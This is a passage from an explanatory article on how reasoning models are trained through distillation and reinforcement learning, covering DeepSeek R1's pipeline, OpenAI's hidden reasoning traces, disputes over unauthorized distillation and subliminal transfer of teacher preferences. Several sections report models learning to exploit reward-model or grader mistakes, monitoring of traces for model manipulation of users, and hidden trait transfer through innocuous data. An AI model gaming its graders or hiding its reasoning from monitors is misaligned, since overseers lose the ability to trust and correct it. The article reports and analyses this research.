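The RL run roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0% on AIME and was the reasoning model that Qwen's own developers had released at that size, so it was not a weak baseline. Training on R1's traces probably worked better because they include full solutions to problems that the student could seldom solve. In RL, the student has to find such a solution by chance before training can reinforce it. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that training on even a small number of teacher examples can beat RL on the same base model. The distilled model more often tried several approaches to a problem and kept track of its own reasoning.

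R1's own ability came largely from RL on a much bigger model, with some supervised stages added, and it reached 79.8% on the 2024 AIME. The experiment therefore compares copying the results of a very large RL run with doing a smaller run from scratch, and it leaves out the compute used to train R1. A developer whose model is already the best available has no stronger model to copy. The DeepSeek researchers conclude that distillation is economical and effective, but that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more RL.

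Qwen2.5-32B has since done better with traces from newer teachers. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected correct solutions to about 500,000 mathematics problems from two models, an updated R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Qwen2.5-32B reached 78.5% on the 2024 AIME after training on the updated R1's traces and 82.0% after training on those from gpt-oss. Across five mathematics tests, all four students scored higher with gpt-oss's traces, three of them by about 5 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 21.

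R1's traces were nonetheless easier to learn, with a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 per token compared with about 0.6 for gpt-oss. Li, Xi and colleagues attribute this to R1's tendency to jump between ideas without following them through, which its students learned. When they removed the traces that branched most often, R1's students improved by up to 3.6 points on average. A low training loss therefore doesn't reliably identify a good teacher, even though familiar traces helped small students in earlier experiments.

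### Whether imitation only memorizes

A student model that copies solutions might learn to solve only the kind of problem it has seen. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this by changing the rules after training. In their card game, GeneralPoints, the model combines the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, a 6, a 4 and a 2, one solution is 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 under the training rule and 13 × 2 − 6 + 4 under the test rule. The prompt states the rule, so a model that has learned to do the arithmetic can adapt, but one that has learned to treat every king as 10 will fail.

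The other task, V-IRL, is street navigation from written instructions. The model trains with compass directions such as "northeast", and the test uses relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks also have image versions, in which the researchers changed the color of the cards or moved the route from New York to other cities.

They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT, then continued from that point with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation.

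| What changed in the test | Starting point (%) | After RL (%) | After more SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Type of direction, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Type of direction, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card color | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. Still, the RL-trained model failed about 85% of the card games with new values. Its gains there depended on feedback from a verifier after each answer, which the model could then revise. In a separate comparison on the text version, RL gained 6 points with ten rounds of checking but half a point with one round.

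RL also needed some imitation first. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier could not extract an answer. But when they fine-tuned the model too heavily before RL, RL could not restore its performance under the new rules.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that this experiment did not use long reasoning traces. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, verified traces from a larger Qwen model and tested it on other subjects. After one pass over the data, they saw the familiar pattern of a large improvement in mathematics, little in some other subjects, and worse instruction following. After eight passes, the model had improved in all of these areas. The table compares this training set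 with three others.

| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, with only the final write-up | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| The number game Countdown, long traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

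The Countdown result is the most surprising, because the game is very similar to GeneralPoints, yet training on long traces from it nearly tripled the model's AIME score and helped with science and programming. The two studies also used different models, but the result suggests that what Chu and colleagues saw had more to do with their demonstrations than with imitation itself.

Short training runs can also give misleading results. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first while responses became very long, then recovered as responses got shorter. With the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Weaker models benefited less. InternLM2.5-20B rose only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME after training on the Countdown traces.

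These results show that imitation can generalize, but not that it generalizes as well as RL. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared the two on the same mathematics problems. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on twelve tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

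However, RL had used eight attempts per problem, and therefore far more text. When Hou and colleagues ran SFT on as many correct attempts as RL had produced, about 39,000, most of the difference disappeared. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match RL's total, removed the rest. The larger datasets contained more of the rarer solution methods, which students used to solve additional problems outside mathematics. A student trained on a mixture of 90% traces from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B generalized better than the RL-trained model.

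Nine tenths of that training set came from a model that had been trained with RL, so the result does not show that a developer could have skipped RL. Some of the scores also seem to reflect the format of the answers more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the student trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, far below what random guessing would score.

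Chu and colleagues' results still support the narrower finding that extended fine-tuning on demonstrations of a single rule can tie a model to that rule, while RL from the same starting point did not. The general claim that SFT memorizes is wrong, because a capable model trained for long enough on good, varied traces can improve on subjects well outside those the traces cover.

### New ability or better selection

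RL may teach a model new ways to solve problems or only make it choose better among solutions it could already write. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by measuring pass@k before and after RL. They tested mathematics, programming and problems with images, mostly on Qwen models. The RL-trained models did better at k = 1, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128.

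For example, suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. RL then raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, problems solved | After RL, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Most users would prefer the RL-trained model, because they see one answer and can't check hundreds. The base model nevertheless has the wider range.

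Yue and colleagues found several signs that RL works this way. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model could also solve almost every AIME problem that the RL-trained model could, and it assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound, so lucky guesses do not explain the base model's success.

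By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1's examples did better than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can pass on reasoning patterns that the student did not have.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) instead attributes the wider range to new knowledge from the teacher. In its experiment, a student that trained only on the teacher's responses to questions the base model could already answer still picked up the teacher's way of reasoning. However, its accuracy rose on easier questions and fell on the hardest ones, much as with RL. DeepSeek's own release, which did gain range, was trained on 800,000 examples, so the amount of training may also have played a part.

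Other researchers reply that these RL runs could not show what RL can do because they were too short or used the wrong problems. Many of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained only on GSM8K and MATH, which are fairly easy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much longer run on varied tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. To keep training stable, the researchers periodically reset the reference copy, as DeepSeek had for R1-Zero. The reported gains were 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The gain on logic puzzles is hard to dismiss as minor refinement, but average accuracy alone cannot show whether the model gained new abilities or became better at selecting solutions it could already produce. The starting model had also been distilled from R1, so this run still relied on a teacher.

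A more direct test is to track the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a fair number of these, both familiar and new, became solvable during ordinary RL. The model also lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains as training continued. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve problems it previously could not. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's level.

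However, a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the newly solved problems may have been ones the model could already solve on rare occasions.

At such low rates, it is hard to distinguish selecting existing abilities from creating new ones. Suppose a problem requires two unusual steps, each of which the model takes 1% of the time. It will take both in one attempt out of 10,000. If training on easier problems raises each rate to 50%, the model will take both in a quarter of its attempts. The base model could already take each step, but in practice the model has learned to solve a new problem.

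Studies of models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were almost absent early in RL and became active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changed how likely a model was to produce particular outputs but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns a small group of new features and the second a single kind of representation.

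The evidence best supports a limited version of Yue and colleagues' claim. Standard RL runs mostly teach a model to reliably solve problems it already solved occasionally, and the model stops solving some problems it solved only rarely. Longer runs and better-chosen problems can somewhat extend the range of problems it can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes choosing training problems by how often the model being trained solves them in many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that researchers report which problems a model could solve before training but can no longer solve afterward, because most of the benefit of its own method came from preventing such losses.

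### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

If a teacher's traces extend what a student can do and RL makes the student more reliable, a developer can train on the traces first and then apply RL. Since 2025, several groups have tried to improve on this sequence with mixed-policy methods, which include a teacher's traces in RL so that the model can still learn when all its own attempts fail. Many of these groups reported better results than with SFT followed by RL.

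*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this advantage to two software bugs that had weakened the SFT runs used for comparison. One was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. Training software often splits a batch of examples into smaller pieces to save memory, but with a certain DeepSpeed setting, only the first piece affected the update. The other bug averaged the loss incorrectly. If one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, the average per token is 0.55. The faulty code would average 1.0 and 0.5 to get 0.75, which gave too much weight to short responses.

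With correct code, supervised fine-tuning on about 46,000 of R1's solutions, followed by 500 steps of reinforcement learning, did better in mathematics than every mixed method in the comparison.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics tests (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, shared set of tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed-policy method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

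The difference was largest for Llama, whose pretraining included less mathematics. After SFT, it began RL with a reward of about 60%, while the mixed methods started near zero and improved slowly. On three tests outside mathematics, however, the simple sequence gave the Qwen model an average of 59.9%, compared with 62.5% for the best mixed method.

The RL stage also helped outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, the Qwen model scored 24.6% after SFT, no better than guessing among the four options, and 40.6% after RL. The DeepSpeed bug had been present since September 2024, so it may also have lowered SFT scores in other comparisons that used the same setting.

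The choice of SFT traces affects how much a model gains from RL. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, selected two equally large training sets from a pool of correct solutions, one with solutions that took very different routes to the answer and one with solutions that resembled each other. After SFT on one of these sets, each model went through the same RL. On types of puzzle that had not appeared in SFT, the share that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 solved within eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher if it had started from the diverse set. Across all puzzles, the model trained on the diverse set solved 1,133 that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other solved.

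One likely reason is that diverse traces leave RL with more problems that have both successes and failures to learn from. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts has mixed results is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

Suppose one model always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half, while another solves each problem on half of its attempts. Both have 50% accuracy. In groups of eight attempts, the first model never gets both right and wrong answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing. The second gets such mixed results on more than 99% of its problems. Zhang, Wu and Li found a small difference of this kind between two models before RL. Of 64 mathematics problems, the model trained on diverse solutions had mixed results on 35 and the other on 30.

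A single teacher can provide enough variety to improve results. When one 4-billion-parameter model wrote all the candidate solutions, choosing diverse ones still raised pass@8 by 3 to 6 points on average over ten mathematics tests.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines the token-by-token feedback of SFT with RL's use of the student's own attempts. The loss is the same as in on-policy self-distillation, except that the teacher is a separate model. At each position in the attempt, it is

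Σ P_student(v) · ln( P_student(v) / P_teacher(v) ), summed over every possible next token v.

Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence because it weights differences by the student's probabilities, whereas ordinary distillation weights them by the teacher's.

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point, "add" and "multiply". The student gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the teacher gives each 0.5. The loss at this point is

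0.7 · ln(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 · ln(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.1532 ≈ 0.082.

In practice, the software can score only the token the student wrote. If the student writes "add", which it gives a higher probability than the teacher does, the penalty is ln(0.7 / 0.5), or about 0.34. If it writes "multiply", the reward is about 0.51. Over many attempts, the average penalty is again 0.082. The teacher only has to read the attempt, which takes much less computation than writing one.

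*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, cites results from Qwen's developers, who compared on-policy distillation with RL on an 8-billion-parameter model. Both methods started from a model that had already been through ordinary distillation.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
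| Followed by RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab then ran its own version, in which SFT on 400,000 prompts with traces from QwQ-32B brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company estimated that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On-policy distillation used about a ninth of the computation needed to train on that many traces, or a thirtieth if generating the traces is included. These savings are relative to an extrapolated SFT run and exclude the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes require.

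Another of the company's experiments compares the computation needed to find a good strategy with that needed to learn one already found. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. RL had taken 70 steps to reach its final level, and the copy matched it in fewer than ten, with 50 to 100 times less computation. The researchers suggest that RL spends most of its computation searching for strategies, and that distillation is a faster way to learn a strategy once RL has found it. The same may be true of R1 and its students, although R1 was also much larger than they were.

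On-policy distillation largely removes the mismatch behind compounding errors, because the student trains on text that contains its own mistakes. But it still requires a teacher better at the task. The loss reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so it doesn't reward the student for surpassing the teacher. The student must also be able to write something worth evaluating, which is why Thinking Machines Lab began with so much ordinary distillation.

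The teacher does not have to be larger than the student, or even better overall. For its AIME result, Thinking Machines Lab used Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the student's base model, because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model assumed in the cost figures. In another experiment, the company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for on-policy distillation. Although the original was worse at the document questions, this training brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the document score to 41%.

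A teacher that is given the solution is a poor substitute for a more skilled one. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy self-distillation worsened performance on long reasoning traces in five models that Qwen and OLMo's developers had already trained to reason at length.

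## Where released models get their reasoning traces

Developers of released models seldom choose between imitation and reinforcement learning as neatly as researchers do in experiments. Their reports describe long training sequences in which people, older models, stronger models and the model itself all write or edit traces. These reports, and what outsiders can observe, are evidence of what developers do but not of what effect it has. A company that trains on a stronger model's traces rarely trains a second copy without them, so usually nobody knows how good the released model would have been without those traces. Companies also choose what to disclose, and few publish their training data.

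### How DeepSeek made R1

R1-Zero learned to reason through RL alone, but it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace, and people found its reasoning hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the researchers turned that reasoning into a model for ordinary users:

1. R1-Zero attempted several thousand varied problems, several times each, and the researchers kept attempts with a right answer and a readable format. People rewrote some of these traces in a conversational style. A language model used the rewritten traces as examples and rewrote more, and people checked its work. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the collection.
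2. The resulting model went through RL with answer keys and test cases, much as R1-Zero had. To discourage mixing, it also earned a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered its performance, which the researchers accepted for the sake of readability.
3. The model from step 2 wrote traces for a much larger set of problems. The researchers kept the correct ones, added examples of other tasks and used all 804,745 examples for SFT.
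4. A second round of RL lasted 1,700 updates. In the last 400, the model also practiced general requests and earned rewards for being helpful and harmless.
5. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on R1's examples to produce the distilled students.

The examples in step 3 average 5,355 tokens, so the set has about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain the base model. About 627,000 examples are reasoning problems, nearly all in mathematics and programming. The rest cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. They make up 22% of the examples but 6% of the tokens, because their responses are much shorter.

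People and other models contributed at every step, though seldom by solving the problems.

| Step | Main author of the traces | Contributions from people and other models |
|---|---|---|
| First traces | R1-Zero | People and a language model rewrote them, and people checked the result. DeepSeek-V3 corrected the formatting, translated passages in the wrong language and wrote up the solutions. |
| First RL | The model in training | Problems, answer keys and test cases |
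| Large training set | The model from the first RL | V3 judged answers that a simple rule could not check. It also supplied many of the general examples, and people checked the traces it wrote for them. |
| Second RL | The model in training | Two reward models, one trained on V3's comparisons of responses and the other on responses labeled safe or unsafe |
| Distilled students | Mostly R1 and its earlier versions | The same contributions as in the large training set |

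DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, mainly wrote up R1-Zero's solutions and judged answers, and neither job requires a model that is better at the problems than the one being trained. V3 was told to write up the solutions without adding new reasoning or trying to solve the question, and it was given the correct answer for comparison when judging.

The researchers also tested the model after each step.

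| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| After the first traces | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| After the first RL | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| After the large training set | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| R1, after the second RL | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

The extra work brought little improvement in mathematics and science. R1 finished two points above R1-Zero on AIME, but four points below it on graduate-level science and nine below it on China's high school mathematics olympiad. The large gains were in following instructions and in programming. Training on a few thousand rewritten traces gave the base model a score of 59.0% on AIME, compared with 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training, but producing those traces had first required millions of attempts by R1-Zero.

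DeepSeek had the traces rewritten mostly for commercial reasons. Users like traces that sound like a person thinking aloud, and R1's traces use "I", where R1-Zero's tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. The researchers warn that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it reflects DeepSeek's engineering and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence.

For tasks whose answers can't be reliably checked, such as writing, the researchers relied more on examples prepared by people. They limited RL on these tasks to a few hundred updates, because with longer training the model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

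### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

In January 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Later that year, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees reviewing their paper for the journal *Nature* that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models. They acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web text that included AI-generated material.

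DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot directly check whether it copied OpenAI's examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees and an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but he pointed out that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it was good enough without those examples. The replications are the stronger evidence, although they show only that DeepSeek did not need to copy.

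### Models that openly learned from others

Once R1's weights and traces were public, other developers could use R1 as a teacher. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia fine-tuned models derived from Meta's Llama on R1's traces, then trained the largest one further with RL. After the RL training, that model outscored R1 on graduate-level science questions. Much as in the later rounds of rStar-Math, the model learned from a stronger teacher at first but was not limited to that teacher's level.

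According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang and colleagues, 2025), the largest Qwen3 models were trained first on traces from QwQ-32B, the developers' own older model, and then with RL. The smaller Qwen3 models learned mainly from the larger ones, a choice supported by the developers' own comparison, in which on-policy distillation beat RL.

These pipelines all use imitation before RL, and R1's alternates between the two. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested this order on small models with school and competition mathematics. RL alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by RL beat both. Distillation raised pass@k for large k, so RL had more occasional successes to reinforce. Limozin and colleagues also found an advantage for this sequence. These results suggest that developers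 have good reason to want a teacher even if they plan to rely on RL.

By 2026, developers, including American ones, were commonly using open models from China as teachers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by a developer of the American Olmo models, reports that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models. Outsiders can tell because Nvidia, unusually, publishes the data it uses after pretraining. The Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed models. Many public datasets also come from other models. Hwang and colleagues list s1K, OpenThoughts, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos as collections of traces written by large reasoning models.

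*Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on models specialized in cybersecurity, explains how its developers chose teachers. They fine-tuned three Qwen models with 27 to 122 billion parameters and found that even the smaller ones learned reliably from detailed traces by three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Kimi K2.7. When traces skipped intermediate inferences, the smaller models copied the short form without learning the computation behind it. The developers therefore chose teachers whose reasoning was explicit enough for the student's capacity, rather than simply picking the teacher with the best scores. This is a case analysis, not a controlled comparison, but it agrees with the experiments on small students and strong teachers.

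### Paying people for solutions and grading criteria

Companies still pay people to demonstrate how to do some tasks, especially professional work that has no answer key. *OpenAI Looks to Replace the Drudgery of Junior Bankers' Workload* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. These financial models are spreadsheets that project, for example, how a merger would affect a company. They depend on many judgments, so two competent bankers could produce different versions.

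At $150 an hour, human-written reasoning traces are practical only in small amounts. If each of R1's 627,000 reasoning examples had taken a person an hour to write, they would have cost about $94 million in total. *Scientific American* puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for its base model.

Experts can also write grading criteria, which are more reusable than solutions because a developer can apply them to any number of attempts. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on criteria for judging a model's answers in 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might award points for advising emergency care or deduct them for recommending a dangerous dose. HealthBench is a test, but a developer can also use such criteria to reward a model's answers in RL, where the model writes its own reasoning traces.

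A person or a program still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. If a language model does this, the model in training may learn to satisfy the grader without giving better answers. DeepSeek limited RL on general tasks because of this problem. The bankers' and physicians' work doesn't show how much paid expertise contributes to a released model's reasoning, and companies seldom report how many expert examples they use or what happens when they train without them.

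### Why OpenAI hides reasoning traces

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale RL for the model's ability but does not say whether people or other models wrote traces for the early stages of training. Users saw only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning.

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the original traces. It wanted to monitor them, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning, so OpenAI did not want to train the model to make its traces polite or acceptable. Without that training, the traces might contain material that the company did not want to show to users. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages.

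Reasoning traces give a company a competitive advantage because a full trace is better training material than an answer alone, as experiments since GSM8K have shown. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls reasoning traces a prime target for companies that want to copy a model without permission.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a test of how well hiding reasoning traces protects a model from being copied. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents such copying as a safety issue, since the copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the details. The teacher, a model of OpenAI's Astra class, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two copies of the same student model trained on records of this work,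 one with the full traces and the other with only the summaries that users see. Both then received a small amount of RL. The table shows their scores on two cybersecurity tests.

| Condition | ExploitBench, summaries (%) | ExploitBench, full traces (%) | SEC-bench Pro, summaries (%) | SEC-bench Pro, full traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL, largest reasoning budget | 13.9 | 20.3 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
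| After RL, largest reasoning budget | 26.2 | 36.0 | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| After RL, budget of about 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 | – | – |

With the largest budget, about 520,000 tokens, the student trained on full traces scored higher on both tests before and after RL. With the small budget, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, possibly because the one trained on full traces had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

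OpenAI concludes that full traces can teach a student skills that go beyond the tasks in them, and that hiding traces limits how much a copy can learn. The results support this for one kind of teacher, one student and one subject. They do not show why full traces helped, because full traces are longer than summaries as well as more detailed. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It plans to repeat the test with other students and training procedures.

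Hiding traces has not kept them entirely secret. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a large effort in July 2026 to extract them from its models, and outside researchers have also extracted traces. How well the defenses work is in dispute. OpenAI reports that updates cut the average success rate of one kind of test attack from 54.0% to 0.2%, but Javaheri and colleagues found that some defenses that look effective right after distillation fail once the student model is trained with RL.

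OpenAI also tightened its terms of use on November 20, 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, a developer building a competing model may not use OpenAI's models to write training data or problems, grade or rank answers, or select examples. DeepSeek used V3 for most of these tasks when it trained R1. The terms therefore affect even a competitor whose model writes all its own traces, since it may still want another model to supply problems or grade answers.

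### The dispute over unauthorized distillation

Distillation is an ordinary technique, and the dispute is about using it on another company's models without permission. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI offers customers tools for it. Distilling a competitor's models also seems to be common. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Elon Musk acknowledged in court, during a lawsuit against OpenAI, that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

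American companies have objected most strongly to copying by Chinese ones. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described accusations by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which considered such copying a breach of their terms of service. Anthropic gave the most detail, attributing 16 million interactions through more than 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

Sixteen million interactions is about 20 times the number of examples in R1's large training set, which is certainly enough to matter. However, the total combines three companies, and Anthropic judged from the outside which interactions were attempts at distillation. It also does not show how many of the responses included useful reasoning or ended up in a training set.

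Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs for training. This does not necessarily contradict DeepSeek's denial to *Nature*'s referees, which was about the reasoning examples that R1 learned from. DeepSeek could have collected the outputs later or for another model.

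OpenAI linked the core of the July 2026 effort to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. But Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this link. OpenAI declined to share more, citing security, and said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. OpenAI's evidence that someone tried to extract reasoning is therefore much better than the public evidence of who did it.

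The US government has sided with the American companies. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (July 2026) reported that pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic had led officials to threaten sanctions, though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that technology could also address the problem.

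Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). The technique is standard, but the complaint is that the companies used it without permission.

Reuters also reported conflicting views of how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. R1 makes the second view more plausible for reasoning in mathematics and programming, where developers can use answer keys and test cases to train a strong model without a better teacher. It is weaker evidence for tasks that are hard to check, where a stronger model's outputs are more difficult to replace. To measure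 the effect, a Chinese developer would have to train the same model with and without American models' outputs and publish both results, which none has done.

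## Safety effects of learning from a better supervisor and of doing without one

A model that learns from another model's traces can pick up the teacher's preferences along with its skill, sometimes from text that never mentions them. Training a model to reason can also make it more likely to help with harmful requests, even when all the training examples are harmless. A model trained without a teacher, on rewards for right answers, gets no examples of safe conduct from those rewards. The rewards also don't encourage readable reasoning, which developers rely on to catch misbehavior.

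### Preferences hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
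3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before, even though it trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model. They also found it when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces, so it could affect ordinary distillation. Filtering traces for correct answers can't remove a trait that isn't visible in any single example.

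In these experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model for the preference to transfer. In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, a teacher's new preference comes from a small shift in its parameters, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that started with the same parameters learns to match those numbers by shifting in a similar direction, and so picks up the preference. An unrelated model would need a different change to match the same numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that most of the transfer depends on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers.

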